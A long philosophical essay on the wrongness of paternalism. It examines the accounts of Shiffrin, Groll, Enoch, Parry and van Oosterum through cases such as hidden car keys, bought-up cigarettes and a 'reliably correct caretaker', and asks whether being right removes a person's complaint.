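According to Shiffrin, the motive behind a paternalistic act shows a failure to respect at least one of three things: the person's capacity to judge, her capacity to act, and "the propriety of the agent's exerting control" over a sphere that is legitimately hers. If the paternalist is right, that weakens some of these objections much more than others.

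If respecting Fatima's capacity to judge means having a fair opinion of it, then Rob respects it, because his opinion is true and well founded. In that case, Shiffrin's complaint fails, as Quong's did.

The same is true of Malcolm's low opinion of Angus's capacity to act. If Angus complained that Malcolm had no faith in his willpower, Malcolm could fairly ask whether Angus had any faith in it himself.

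Respecting a capacity could instead mean leaving someone room to use it. On this reading, Malcolm fails to respect Angus because, as Fox puts it, he bypasses Angus's critical faculties. Malcolm can't answer this complaint by being right, because even if he knows exactly what Angus would have said, he hasn't given Angus a chance to say it.

But people bypass one another's judgment all the time without disrespect. Malcolm can choose his own dinner without asking Angus, even if Angus knows more about food. He would owe Angus a say only if the dinner were partly Angus's. So bypassing Angus's judgment about cigarettes is disrespectful only if the decision is Angus's, which is Shiffrin's remaining alternative.

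That alternative passes the accuracy test because it contains no estimate of anyone's ability. In the case of the bungling questioner, the person who interrupts him really can ask the question better. Fox even supposes at one point that she believes he could only mangle it, given his abilities and his terrible record as a public speaker. He could agree with all of this and still say that it was his turn to speak. Similarly, Fatima can admit that a reliably correct caretaker knows better than she does and still object that the decision was hers.

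The complaint about control depends on the claim that the matter is the person's to control. Shiffrin doesn't say what belongs to a person's domain, and Begon considers this a gap in the account. A caretaker could use the gap to argue that people have legitimate control only over matters they handle reasonably well. Shiffrin's phrase "just in virtue of being an agent" suggests a reply, because someone who chooses badly is as much an agent as someone who chooses well. But the phrase doesn't explain why being an agent gives anyone authority over her own evenings, or how far that authority goes.

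Shiffrin calls paternalism both an intrusion into a person's range of agency and an insult to it. Cholbi says that paternalism insults people because it intrudes on their rational agency. He asks why it would be even pro tanto wrong to step in on someone's behalf if we have evidence that she really is untrustworthy in using her rational powers. He answers that respect for rational agency requires us to defer to people even when they use it with less than full competence.

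Some intrusions can still be worse than others. Cholbi compares two ways of encouraging a spendthrift to be frugal. One friend insists that he not give her a birthday present. Another disables the pop-up advertisements on his computer that feed his compulsive spending. Cholbi thinks the second friend interferes more with the man's will and that her act is more objectionable.

Shiffrin measures the seriousness of a paternalistic act partly by how central the affected powers are to a person's identity, and partly by how much mistrust the paternalist shows. The first measure works whether or not the paternalist is right. The second is less useful, because a paternalist who is right about someone shows only as much mistrust as the evidence supports.

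### What Malcolm takes over

Shiffrin's account is mixed because she relies on rights but doesn't think paternalism always violates one. Her characterisation of paternalism assumes that people have a domain of their own. Yet she says that A can act within his own rights while "motivated purely by a disrespect for B's agency" and aiming to manoeuvre around it. He is then acting paternalistically even if he violates no distinct right of B's. She therefore treats the motive as central to the special insult of paternalism.

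Malcolm fits this description. He is free to buy the cigarettes, but he aims to affect whether Angus smokes, and he replaces Angus's plan for giving up with his own. Whether Angus smokes is Angus's business, and Malcolm takes charge of it because he thinks he is better placed than Angus to make sure Angus gives up.

Dworkin describes a similar case in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A father who doubts one child's ability to handle money leaves that child's share to a sibling, with instructions to use it for the first child's benefit. The child has no legal claim to the inheritance, and the father doesn't seem to interfere with the child's liberty or, on most conceptions, autonomy. He may still have been paternalistic under Shiffrin's conditions, because he arranged for the sibling's judgment to replace the child's in looking after the child's interests.

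The motive makes a difference in Angus's case. Suppose a trader bought the same cartons every morning to sell in another town. Angus would find the same empty shelves, but he couldn't say that the trader had interfered in his life. So if Malcolm has intruded, it can't be only because the cigarettes are gone.

The difference lies in Malcolm's aim to run Angus's attempt to quit for him, not in his low opinion of Angus. A shopkeeper might hold the same opinion and order extra cartons because he expects Angus to give in. That would be rather cynical, but the shopkeeper would not be taking over Angus's decision, as Malcolm is. Angus can agree that Malcolm is right about his willpower and still object to Malcolm's aim. So on this reading, the emphasis on motive doesn't make Angus's complaint depend on Malcolm's being wrong.

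It does make the complaint harder to understand. Angus has no claim that the shops stock his brand, so Malcolm must be taking over how Angus manages his own attempt to give up. If Angus has a claim that others not take this over, he seems to have a right against what Malcolm did. Otherwise, it isn't clear what Malcolm owed him.

Nicolas Cornell raises a more general problem about motives in *A Third Theory of Paternalism*. He agrees with Shiffrin that paternalism need not aim at anyone's good, and that it is wrong because it involves a kind of insult. But he denies that a person's intention generally affects whether an act is permissible. In an example he borrows from Judith Jarvis Thomson, Alfred wants to hasten his dying wife's death and buys what he thinks is poison, but it is actually the only cure for her illness. His intention shows something terrible about him, but surely it doesn't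 make it wrong to give her the cure. Similarly, Malcolm's motive might give us reason to criticise him without making it wrong for him to buy cigarettes.

The two cases differ somewhat. Alfred's wife needs the medicine, so there is a powerful reason to give it to her whatever he intends, while Malcolm has no comparable reason to empty the shops. The example of the trader who buys the same cartons also suggests that people care why someone is doing this to them. But even if Cornell is right about motives in general, Shiffrin could still say that Angus has a complaint against Malcolm's attitude towards him. This complaint would be weaker, because it would give Angus grounds to blame Malcolm but not to say that Malcolm should have left the cigarettes on the shelf.

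### Refusing to enforce an unfair contract

Motive also matters to Shiffrin because she wants to defend the unconscionability doctrine in contract law, which allows a court to refuse to enforce a bargain that is grossly unfair or exploits one of the parties. Suppose a borrower has agreed to a ruinous rate of interest, and the lender sues for the money. Critics call it paternalistic for the court to refuse the lender, because the borrower was an adult and accepted the terms.

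Shiffrin answers that it depends on why the court refuses. As Begon reports her argument, people who make a contract have no right to the state's unqualified help in upholding it. The state may decline because it doesn't want to take part in exploitation. That reason concerns the state's own conduct and implies no distrust of the borrower's abilities. She may have been right that this was the best loan available to her, and the court doesn't substitute its judgment about borrowing for hers when it refuses to help collect the interest.

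Friends can refuse to help for the same kind of reason. Groll notes, crediting Micah Lott, that if Rob hides his own keys mainly because he doesn't want to be implicated in Fatima's harming herself, his act may not be straightforwardly paternalistic. Being right is useful here, because someone deciding whether to help with a plan has good reason to find out how harmful it is. A reliably correct caretaker may therefore use its knowledge to decide when to refuse. But this justifies only refusing to help. Rob can't defend hiding Fatima's keys on the same grounds, because he wouldn't be helping her by leaving them where they were.

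But the lender is exploiting the borrower, and nobody is exploiting Fatima. Rob doesn't want to be involved because the concert would be bad for her, so his concern about his own part in it is hard to separate from his concern for her. One way to tell them apart is to see how he reacts if she finds another lift. He will be satisfied if he only wanted no part in it, but if he starts ringing her other friends to warn them off, he was trying to control where she went.

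Peter de Marneffe has criticised Shiffrin for combining this defence with a definition of paternalism based on motive. If only the motive matters, he argues, she doesn't need to find a good non-paternalist justification for the doctrine. It is enough that a non-paternalist motive is psychologically possible, however weak the justification. And a good justification doesn't show that the doctrine is free of paternalism if the state actually acts from a different motive.

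Both points seem right, but most of Shiffrin's defence survives them. A weak justification might clear the court of paternalism, but it would still be a poor reason for leaving the lender unpaid. We can't infer from a good justification what motivated judges in the past, but a judge can use it to apply the doctrine without insulting the borrower. The defence is weaker when a court enforces the loan at a lower rate of interest, because the court is then helping with a contract whose terms it has changed and can't simply say that it preferred not to be involved.

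### Whether the account is too broad

One of Quong's objections to Shiffrin's account uses an example in which he refuses to lend someone £50 because he fears she will spend it on heroin. The £50 is within his own sphere of control, so he concludes that Shiffrin can't call the refusal paternalistic, though it plainly is. Begon replies that Quong is trying to influence what the borrower does to her body, which is within her control. Shiffrin can therefore count the refusal as paternalistic for the same reason as Malcolm's purchases.

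Quong also thinks that Shiffrin's definition is too broad. Like most people, he doesn't regard the interruption at the conference as paternalism, so his own definition requires an attempt to improve the other person's welfare, interests or values. Fox agrees with the criticism but thinks that it applies to Quong's definition too. The person who interrupts shares the questioner's aim of getting an answer, so she is trying to advance one of his interests. Similarly, an impartial utilitarian might interfere in people's lives to raise total happiness, and make someone happier without caring about him in particular. Fox's definition therefore requires that a paternalist act for the other person's own sake.

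This dispute is largely about the word "paternalism". Fox calls the interruption "a pure form of insult", and so accepts that the questioner has a complaint. Fox also thinks the most important reason to worry about paternalism is that it intrudes into people's spheres of autonomous agency. Fox and Shiffrin are therefore close on what is wrong with the act. They disagree about whether kindness puts some intrusions in a category of their own. Fox thinks it does, because kindness softens the insult.

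Only kindness towards the person affected lessens the insult. Fox says that if the burglar gave the proceeds to the poor, he might have a partial excuse, but the owner would have no reason to feel less insulted, because he didn't do it for her.

But kindness does not always make an intrusion easier to bear. Fox imagines a friend who defends the questioner by telling off the person who interrupted and handing him back the floor. The questioner might well feel more patronised by the friend than by the interruption. Fox explains this by the harm the questioner fears to the friendship. Shiffrin could explain it more simply by saying that standing up for himself was also the questioner's to do.

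The breadth of Shiffrin's account makes it harder for her to say that the insult is special. De Marneffe points out that governments constantly substitute their judgment for their citizens'. When a government sets a speed limit, it overrules drivers who think they could safely go faster, but few of them feel that it is treating them like children. Shiffrin could answer that how fast to drive on a shared road isn't legitimately up to each driver. That seems right, but then substituting one's judgment for another person's is insulting only within that person's domain, so the boundary of the domain distinguishes insulting substitutions from ordinary ones.

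### Whether there can be an intrusion without a right

Groll thinks the word "substitution" already implies this boundary. A substitution can be a mere change of order. In one of his examples, Bob Gainey starts an ice hockey game on the left wing for the Montreal Canadiens, and Mats Naslund replaces him after 45 seconds without taking anything that belonged to him.

Paternalism is different, because the paternalist often acts before the other person has formed any judgment for his to replace. We say that Rob has substituted his judgment for Fatima's because he has inserted it where hers belongs. Nobody would say the same of Fatima if she got her way against him.

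Groll therefore finds it puzzling that Shiffrin allows for paternalism that violates no rights. Shiffrin already holds that certain matters are legitimately within a person's control, so she could naturally add that the person has a claim against others who try to substitute their judgment for that person's in those matters. Malcolm would then violate a right, though not a property right. When Shiffrin says that he need not violate any "distinct" right, she might mean only that he need not violate a separate right such as a property right.

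She may have had a reason to stop short of this. Rights usually protect people against what others do, but a right against Malcolm would have to depend on why he did it, because the trader who buys the same cartons doesn't violate it. Someone can also disrespect a person's authority without infringing it. Suppose a man never enters his neighbour's garden, but spends the summer urging her gardener, behind her back, to plant what the man thinks best. He hasn't trespassed, and the gardener is free to listen to him, but she could fairly complain that he was trying to run her garden, even if he was right about what to plant.

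Her complaint assumes that the garden is hers to run. Shiffrin assumes the same about a person's own life when she writes of a "legitimate" sphere of agency, and Groll says this brings her very close to including the violation of a right in the definition of paternalism. The four conditions include no argument that Fatima has such a sphere. Someone who doubts that she does could accept all four and deny that hiding the keys ever meets the condition that the decision be hers.

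## A right to control who may act for one's own good

Shiffrin assumes that people have a domain of their own without saying where it ends. Mill gave each person sovereignty over conduct that concerns only himself, but Groll repeats a familiar worry that hardly any conduct concerns only one person. Fatima's plan to take Rob's car, for example, also concerns Rob. Groll thinks we can avoid drawing such boundaries by asking why Rob is acting instead of what sort of decision he has interfered with. If Rob is acting for Fatima's good without her authority, he has taken charge of her good, which belongs to her.

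### When a refusal makes a person's good irrelevant

Groll had part of this idea before he thought of it as a right. Van Oosterum (2024), in *Paternalism and Exclusion*, retells a medical case from Groll's *Paternalism, Respect, and the Will* (2012). A patient doesn't want an operation, and her doctor treats that wish as one factor in working out what would be good for her. The doctor may give the wish great weight, since an unwanted operation is frightening. The patient could still be annoyed, because she meant her refusal to settle the matter and so to make it irrelevant whether the operation would be good for her.

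In Groll's terms, the patient wants the doctor to treat her will as structurally decisive, which means not weighing it against her good at all, whether she has chosen wisely or foolishly. If her will were only substantively decisive, it would settle the matter by outweighing the other considerations, and a weightier consideration could override it.

Suppose a reliably correct caretaker calculates that Fatima would do better at home. By Groll's standard, the caretaker is right about her welfare but has misused her will. Fatima can accept every figure in the calculation and still object that it should never have been used to decide where she went.

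Van Oosterum compares the patient's refusal to what the legal philosopher Joseph Raz called an exclusionary reason, a reason not to act on certain other reasons, even sound ones. Raz gives the example of Ann, a banker who must decide on a financial deal at the end of an exhausting day. Her tiredness is a reason not to act on her own best judgment of the deal. In another example, Colin promises his wife to base decisions about their son's education only on the boy's interests. If a cheaper school would leave Colin more money for himself, that still counts in its favour, but he has promised not to act on it.

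Ann and Colin have different kinds of exclusionary reasons. Ann should set her judgment aside because it is probably poor tonight, and if she somehow knew she was thinking clearly, she could go ahead. Colin's reason doesn't depend on how well he judges, because he promised someone. Groll needs the patient's refusal to work like Colin's promise. If doctors had to ignore a patient's good only because they often misjudge it, a doctor who never misjudged it could operate despite the refusal.

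### Enoch on acting on a justified doubt

Enoch's account of paternalism also relies on an exclusionary reason. He thinks a justified belief can't wrong someone, so he locates the wrong in how the paternalist uses it. He borrows Quong's case of a friend who refuses a loan because he expects the borrower to spend it on drugs. Van Oosterum reports that Enoch thinks the friend goes wrong when he acts on this belief and ignores the borrower, who asks what business it is of his. The borrower's autonomy gives the friend a reason not to act on his doubts, much as a juror has a reason not to act on an inadmissible confession.

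This complaint easily passes the accuracy test. An exclusionary reason is most useful when the doubt is justified, because we hardly need a special reason to ignore considerations that are unsound anyway.

Enoch is less clear about what he wants to exclude. Autonomy might forbid the lender to act on his doubts about the borrower's judgment, or on the fact that refusing the loan would be good for the borrower. Usually the lender acts on both. But someone may knowingly sacrifice his own good for a cause, and a friend who thwarts him for his own good need not doubt his judgment. If autonomy excluded only doubts about judgment, it would give this friend no reason to hold back. Van Oosterum attributes the broader exclusion to Enoch, and it protects people better.

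The caretaker's accuracy may still matter, depending on what Enoch means by autonomy. In *Paternalism Is Not Less Wrong in Intimate Relationships*, Bengtson and Midtgaard describe a distinction from his later work between autonomy as nonalienation, which means living by one's own values and deep commitments, and autonomy as sovereignty, which means having the last say. Enoch imagines asking his daughter for the salt at dinner. She refuses because of the health risks, and still refuses after he tells her that he knows the risks and that it is his body. She has denied him the last say, but no deep commitment of his depends on salty food.

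If the exclusionary reason protects sovereignty, his daughter can't answer his objection by being right about his health or even his values. If it protects nonalienation, a caretaker who knew someone's deep commitments could sometimes serve her autonomy by overriding her choice. Malcolm might make this argument about Angus, who wants to stop smoking. Enoch thinks nonalienation is the more basic value, but that sovereignty matters more in some settings, especially politics. The state should treat people's choices as conclusive evidence of their commitments, even when the two don't match, because looking deeper is not the state's business. So an official can't use an accurate finding about a citizen's deeper values to justify overruling her, though it is harder to say whether a friend could.

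### Groll's right, and why he gave up the insult view

By 2018 Groll had reached a view that depends much less on what the paternalist thinks of anyone. He holds that each competent person has a right to be the only one who acts solely, or overridingly, for her own good. Anyone else who wants to act for her good needs her authorisation.

Rob hides his own keys for the sake of Fatima's hearing, and he doesn't care whether she wants his help. Fatima is competent and hasn't authorised his help, so he violates her right to control who may act for her own good, although he takes nothing of hers and is free to keep his car at home. Sheintul (2022), in *On the Normative Connection between Paternalism and Rights*, points out that Rob would not violate this right if he hid the keys mainly to save petrol, even though Fatima would still miss the concert.

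Groll used to think that the paternalist's insulting or disrespectful motive made his act wrong, and that we could see this without thinking about rights. He now says that criticisms from de Marneffe and Enoch have "more or less" convinced him otherwise, and he was probably right to change his mind. He still thinks Rob's motive matters, but because of what Rob has taken upon himself to do rather than what Rob thinks of her.

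He also extends his point about "substitution" to accounts on which paternalism is wrong because it interferes with a person's liberty or diminishes her autonomy. He suspects that these accounts also rely on an unstated right. But a right to liberty alone would probably not cover Rob's hiding his own keys.

Groll's right covers several cases that were difficult for the other accounts. Malcolm violates it when he buys up Angus's cigarettes, but a trader who buys the same cartons to sell elsewhere does not. A caretaker who secretly buys the last concert tickets for Fatima's sake also violates it, even though she never finds out. Neither Malcolm nor the caretaker can defend the purchase by showing that their judgment was good, because the right doesn't depend on good judgment. Similarly, a neighbour who mows someone's lawn without permission can't defend himself by showing that he mowed it well.

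Only competent people have this right, so the father who keeps his ten-year-old at home doesn't violate it, but Groll still calls the father's decision paternalistic.

The word "overridingly" is ambiguous. Sheintul reads it as "primarily". In that case, Rob could escape the charge by acquiring an equally strong selfish motive, such as wanting company that evening. It would be odd if this improved his position. But Groll also writes of someone whose concern for another person's good overrides his concern for whether she wants the help. On that reading, the selfish motive makes no difference, because Rob has still let her good override her refusal.

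### Gifts, surprise parties and partners

A right this broad seems to make ordinary kindness wrong. People give presents and throw surprise parties for others' good, and they can't ask permission without spoiling the surprise. Groll answers that the giver can normally presume implicit authorisation. Someone who donates to Oxfam may be moved mainly by the recipients' good, but he would hesitate if he learned that they didn't want the help. Groll thinks there is something morally wrong with a kindness if the giver knows it is unwelcome or doesn't care whether it is.

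Sheintul doubts that this answer is enough. Amy knows that her co-worker Sam enjoys reading, and she buys him a book for his birthday, mainly to make him happy. If Sam has a right to be the only one who acts mainly for his own good, Amy seems to infringe it, even if permissibly. But someone who permissibly infringes a right usually still owes its holder something, such as an apology, and Amy obviously doesn't owe Sam one. Groll might say that Sam has waived his right. Sheintul replies that Sam never said so, and that being co-workers is hardly the kind of relationship in which people waive such a right tacitly.

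Groll's account may survive this difficulty. By custom, a visitor may walk up a stranger's garden path and ring the bell without being told they can, and the owner can withdraw that permission by putting up a sign. Birthday presents between colleagues might work in the same way, so that Amy has Sam's authorisation and doesn't infringe his right. Groll would then need to say more about how customs can authorise people to act for one another's good.

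In a second version of the story, Sam says that he dislikes reading and doesn't want a book. Amy thinks he is missing out and gives him one anyway. Groll can explain why this wrongs Sam, but Sheintul offers a different explanation. Sam gets to decide which presents he accepts, and Amy took over that decision by ignoring what he said. Sheintul argues only that if paternalism always infringes some right, a right against this is a better candidate than the one Groll proposes, and doesn't insist that people have such a right. The two explanations give different results if Amy ignores Sam's request because she wants to borrow the book herself. She doesn't violate the right Groll proposes, because she isn't acting for Sam's good, but she still disregards his decision.

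Being right about the pleasures of reading doesn't help Amy on either account. Sheintul's account, however, needs a list of the matters that belong to Sam. Sheintul suggests starting from the philosopher Martha Nussbaum's list of central human capabilities, which leads to matters such as health, education, play, religion and intimate relationships. Fatima's hearing would clearly qualify. But relying on a list brings back the problem Groll was trying to avoid, which is how to draw the boundaries.

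Partners constantly look after each other without asking first. Groll thinks that entering such a relationship involves an "authority swap", in which each partner gives the other an open-ended but limited permission to act for his or her good. Students likewise give a professor limited authority to run a course partly for their benefit, so the professor may make them hand in drafts they would rather not write. Groll denies that he is inventing an authorisation whenever an action seems harmless, because whether one exists depends on the details of the relationship and of past agreements.

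Bengtson and Midtgaard agree that consent makes a difference, but doubt that intimacy implies consent to paternalism. They imagine a woman who often falls for men who break her heart, and who talks about it all the time with a close friend. The friend intercepts a message to her from a man who looks like another mistake. Bengtson and Midtgaard think the woman could be grateful for years of sympathy and still be furious, because it is her love life, "messed up as it is". It would be quite different if she had asked her friend to stop her before she got too deep into such relationships.

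Groll need not disagree, since he says the permission is limited. But the example suggests that it is often narrower than the partner who uses it would like to think. It also shows that a friend doesn't gain authority by knowing someone well. Bengtson and Midtgaard mention a stranger with "a highly effective algorithm", who might know a person's interests better than her intimates do. On Groll's view, such a stranger would have even less authority than the friend, despite knowing more.

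Groll should let accuracy count when it is about what a person wants others to do for her, rather than about what would benefit her. Someone who reliably knows which presents people would welcome, for example, can give more presents without wronging anyone. In Fatima's case, a caretaker with this kind of accuracy would know that she wants others to leave her hearing alone.

### Parry on using another person's good

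Jonathan Parry, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, explains sovereignty over one's good as a normative power, which is an ability to change, by one's own decision, what others may do. A patient who consents to surgery uses such a power to make it permissible for the surgeon to cut her. In *Why Paternalism Is Wrong (When It Is Wrong)*, Parry (2026) argues that each competent person also has a right to control how others may use her good, as she does with her body and property. On his view, people who try to benefit her "without adequately consulting" her will trespass on a domain that is hers to control. They also treat her as if she lacked that right.

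Van Oosterum, discussing an earlier, unpublished paper of Parry's, explains that using a person's good means justifying one's action by saying that it would be good for her. Parry calls bodies and property material resources, and the reasons that come from a person's well-being normative resources. In Quong's example of the loan, the borrower can make his own good "inadmissible", so the lender can't justify a refusal by saying that it is for the borrower's benefit, though presumably he can still say that he would rather keep his money.

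Parry's earlier idea concerns what can justify an act, while Groll's right concerns the motive behind it. Suppose Rob hides Fatima's keys out of spite and, when she complains, replies that he has saved her hearing. He didn't act for her good, so he hasn't violated Groll's right. But he is using her good as a justification after she has ruled that out. Now suppose he hides them purely to protect her hearing, although her brakes are failing and she might kill a pedestrian. Groll would say he violates her right. On Parry's earlier account, the danger to the pedestrian could justify hiding the keys without any appeal to her good.

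Parry seems to have changed the view, or at least how he presents it. In a Cambridge talk also called *Why Paternalism is Wrong (When it is Wrong)*, Parry (2024) said that each of us controls *whether* others may use our good, and that once we reject a beneficial intervention, others may not cite its benefits to justify intervening. The trespass was trying to benefit people against their will. In the abstract of the 2026 paper, he says that we control *how* others may use our good, describes the fault as failing to consult our will adequately, and no longer mentions what others may cite. Abstracts leave a lot out, so this doesn't show that he has dropped the earlier claim.

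The new wording covers more cases. If a doctor operates before his patient wakes up because he fears she will refuse, he has not consulted her, though he has not acted against a refusal. The 2024 wording handles this case less well, especially if she would have agreed.

On either wording, Fatima's complaint remains when Rob is right about her good. Rob can use her good as a justification only if hiding the keys benefits her, just as a neighbour can use her ladder only if it reaches his roof. Parry thinks the trespasser also treats her as lacking a right, so he can explain why she might feel insulted too. But as with Fox's burglar, the insult comes from ignoring a right and doesn't require a false opinion of anybody.

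The word "adequately" is harder to apply to a caretaker who can predict what people will say. If it knows that Fatima would refuse and goes ahead, it has noted her will and disregarded it, which can hardly be adequate. A neighbour who asks to borrow a ladder, hears "no" and takes it anyway has barely consulted the owner. If the caretaker knows that she would agree and acts without asking, it is less obvious whether that is adequate. Owners usually expect others to ask first, even those who could correctly guess the answer.

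Midtgaard and Pedersen (2024), in *Paternalistic Discrimination*, apply a similar idea to policies that single out one group for its own good, such as health rules that apply only to poor citizens. They argue that these policies disrespect members of the group by denying them a moral power over their own good that everyone else keeps. This is a pro tanto wrong even if the policy makes them better off. The wrong is also comparative, so it adds to whatever is wrong with paternalism in general.

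Their argument creates a dilemma when groups face different risks. If women are in much more danger than men in a certain park at night, a town could protect women by closing the park to them alone, but that would give men more control over their own good than women have over theirs. Leaving the choice to everyone would respect men and women equally, but more women would be harmed. Better information about the danger would not remove this conflict, because the conflict arises only if the town is right that the risks are unequal. Midtgaard and Pedersen accept that the paternalistic policy could sometimes be justified all things considered.

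### Van Oosterum's objections

Groll, Enoch and Parry all hold that paternalism is wrong in one respect but still sometimes justified. Most of *Paternalism and Exclusion* argues that they can't hold both, because excluding a person's good is too strong a device. Van Oosterum distinguishes two versions. Groll (in 2012) and Enoch exclude a motive, so the person's good is still a sound reason, but others must not act on it. Parry, as van Oosterum reads his earlier work, excludes a justification, so once a person has competently refused, her good no longer helps to make the act right. Van Oosterum compares the second version to a law that prevents drivers from citing a wounded animal's suffering to justify stopping on a motorway.

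Van Oosterum adapts the main example from Arneson. Tom is a young man who is badly upset over a disappointment, perhaps because somebody else has adopted the rabbit he wanted from an animal shelter. He intends to kill himself to express how he feels, although he knows that he will probably change his mind. His friends have begged him to think of his own good, and he has refused. Van Oosterum stipulates that Tom is competent, though one might doubt that anyone in this state is. If he weren't, stopping him would be soft paternalism. Most people would want his friends to stop him even if he is competent.

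If Tom's refusal removes his good as a justification, it is hard to see what could justify stopping him. A defender might distinguish wronging someone from acting wrongly. A man who breaks a promise to meet a friend in order to help a car accident victim wrongs his friend but does the right thing. Van Oosterum replies that Parry can't say this about Tom, because the reason that would make stopping him right is his own good, which he has excluded. If his friends rely on some other reason, such as his parents' grief, van Oosterum thinks they are no longer acting paternalistically.

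The last step depends on defining paternalism by its justification. If paternalism depends on motive, as Groll thinks, friends who stop Tom for his own sake are paternalists even if only his parents' grief can justify stopping him. That answers the dilemma as van Oosterum states it, but it isn't very satisfying. Stopping Tom seems justified chiefly because he has a life ahead of him, and a defender shouldn't have to deny this.

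Parry has suggested a better reply, which van Oosterum reports in a note. Parry's view can combine a negative claim, that a person's good is no longer available to justify the act, with a positive claim, that using it wrongs her as a kind of trespass. One could keep only the positive claim. Tom's good would then still count in favour of stopping him, and might be important enough to outweigh the trespass. Van Oosterum objects that the view would no longer be exclusionary and might not differ much from other kinds of anti-paternalism. But it would keep the distinctive part of Parry's proposal, that Tom's friends trespass on his good rather than on his body or property. Fatima would also have a complaint that Rob's accuracy can't remove.

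Van Oosterum also finds it mysterious that reasons could belong to anybody. The fact that loud music will deafen Fatima is about her, but she doesn't own it as she owns her car. One could answer that Parry needs only the more modest claim that people can control what others may do because of such facts. A person doesn't own the fact that her kidney would save a stranger's life, but if she refuses to give it up, that fact doesn't make it permissible to take it. However, we already accept that her kidney belongs to her. Parry still has to show that a person's good is enough like a kidney to give her the same control over what others may do for its sake, and van Oosterum doubts that he has shown that this power exists.

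For views that exclude only a motive, van Oosterum sets out an argument that goes roughly as follows:

1. Paternalistic interference is wrong if an unexcluded moral reason favours not interfering.
2. A competent person's autonomy or will provides one, namely a reason not to interfere for the sake of her good.
3. So paternalistic interference with a competent person is wrong.

Exclusionary reasons generally have absolute priority over the reasons they exclude, so they would forbid Tom's friends to act for his sake however much good it would do. One could avoid this result by saying that the exclusionary reason usually prevails but that a great enough benefit can defeat it. But Raz himself warned that a reason is no longer distinctive if it is weighed against the reasons it is supposed to exclude. It would be an ordinary reason that is often stronger than the others.

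Groll and Enoch could reply that "wrong" in the conclusion should mean only wrong in one respect. On their view, Tom's good would still be a sound reason to stop him, and his friends' only fault would be acting on that reason when they ought not to. This is consistent but strange, because concern for Tom seems the best motive his friends could have, and we would think less of them if they saved him only to avoid trouble with the police. So there may also be reasons to be moved by someone's good, which could outweigh the reason not to be. These would presumably get stronger the more Tom stood to lose, which brings his welfare back into the argument.

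A defender could instead limit what the reason excludes. Colin's promise to his wife stops him from acting on reasons unrelated to their son's interests, but he may still consider justice to other people. Perhaps Fatima's autonomy similarly excludes only some reasons based on her good. Van Oosterum looks for a principled way to draw this line under each of the three standard theories of well-being and doesn't find one.

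On an objective list theory, things such as knowledge and friendship are good for people whether or not they want them. One would have to say which items autonomy excludes, and people already disagree about what belongs on the list. It would also be strange if goods that a person doesn't recognise helped determine when others wronged her. On a hedonistic theory, one could exclude pleasure and pain up to a threshold. Van Oosterum thinks this works better, but asks why death should pass the threshold if excruciating pain does not. If others set the threshold, the person also seems to lose her authority to decide how much pain to risk. On a desire-satisfaction theory, one could exclude only reasons based on informed desires. But Tom's desire need not be uninformed, so this wouldn't allow his friends to stop him.

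Van Oosterum notes Parry's simpler proposal that a person can exclude only a certain quantity or proportion of her well-being, and answers that this would probably turn into another threshold. It probably would, but people who think rights can give way in an emergency already accept thresholds that nobody can state exactly. The more serious problem is that the caretaker's accuracy would matter again whenever the stakes were high. Rob could justify hiding the keys by what he said about Fatima's hearing only if the stakes were above the threshold, and he would then need to be right about how much she stood to lose.

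Groll's later right largely avoids these problems. Sheintul suggests understanding it as a pro tanto claim right, which others may infringe in exceptional circumstances. Tom's friends can then be right to infringe it. Fatima still has a complaint against a caretaker who is right about her good, and we need not deny that her good is still a reason. But Groll has to give up the idea that her refusal simply ends the discussion, which was what the patient wanted from her doctor.

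Van Oosterum prefers to drop exclusion and weigh a person's good directly against her autonomy, taking into account facts that strengthen or weaken each reason. Tom's friends have a very strong reason to stop him because he would lose so much, and their reason to leave him alone is weaker because the choice doesn't seem very significant even to him. On this view, paternalism is wrong when someone acts on a reason of well-being that a stronger reason defeats. Van Oosterum thinks this preserves the idea that paternalism is pro tanto wrong, because reasons of well-being might generally be weaker.

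But that would show only that paternalism is usually wrong, not that something is wrong with it even when it is justified. On van Oosterum's account, a caretaker who knew the strength of every reason would interfere only when the person's good outweighed her reason of autonomy, and would do nothing wrong by interfering. Van Oosterum could add that the person still has a complaint when her reason of autonomy is outweighed, but would then need to explain why overriding it wrongs her and is not merely a loss to her.

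Enoch objected to an earlier draft that weighing these reasons on another person's behalf may already be interfering in what is not one's business. Van Oosterum answers that this depends on what we value about autonomy. If we value its exercise, some exercises are worth more than others. A doctor may have no business saving an unconscious Jehovah's Witness with a blood transfusion, because refusing blood on religious grounds is a valuable exercise of autonomy. Leaving Tom alone, however, would be callous. Fatima's complaint would then depend partly on how valuable it was for her to choose this concert, and Rob would be entitled to form a view about that too.

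## What could justify a right to choose badly

A caretaker who is right about Fatima's good interferes only when she is about to choose badly, because it has no reason to change her good choices. Against such a caretaker, her right to decide protects only bad choices, so it is fair to ask why she should have it. Her complaint that the decision was hers holds against an accurate caretaker only if the reason for the right holds even when the caretaker is right.

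A right to choose badly could be justified in three main ways. The right might serve people's interests by keeping out meddlers who would make things worse. Choosing for oneself might be part of a good life, however the choices turn out. Or people might have the right simply because they are beings who set their own ends.

### Keeping out people who would make things worse

A right against interference serves people's interests if they generally do better when left alone. In *Against Autonomy*, Conly draws on behavioural economics and social psychology to argue that people choose irrationally so often that they undercut their own goals, and that in many cases a government could advance those goals by stopping them from acting on their decisions. If she is right, this defence of the right is already weak against ordinary governments, and it would be much weaker against a government that was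 reliably correct.

In *What is wrong with anti-paternalism?*, Sládeček (2024) suggests limiting the appeal to people's own judgement to particular situations in which that judgement should be decisive. For instance, Fatima presumably knows better than any official how much she enjoys Napalm Death. This narrower claim is easier to believe, but by stipulation the caretaker also knows how much she enjoys the band and how much she will miss music once she can't hear it.

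A defender might answer that rights are general rules, which apply even where they do no good, just as a speed limit applies to a skilled driver on an empty road. But this defence depends on the risk of error, like Mill's case against a general permission to constrain people. If everyone could recognise the reliably correct caretaker, a rule with an exception for it would serve people's interests better than a rule without one.

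Arneson also objects that the right favors people who choose well. He puts the point aggressively, saying that opposition to paternalism looks like "an ideology of the good choosers". Through no fault of their own, some people are less able to choose well than others, or less disposed to use the ability they have. A perfectly good chooser would gain almost nothing from paternalistic laws, except that they might save her the trouble of deciding, while bad choosers could gain a great deal over a lifetime. Bad choosers also tend to have worse lives, so anyone who gives priority to the worse off should give their gains extra weight. Soft paternalism would help them only somewhat, because many foolish choices are fully voluntary.

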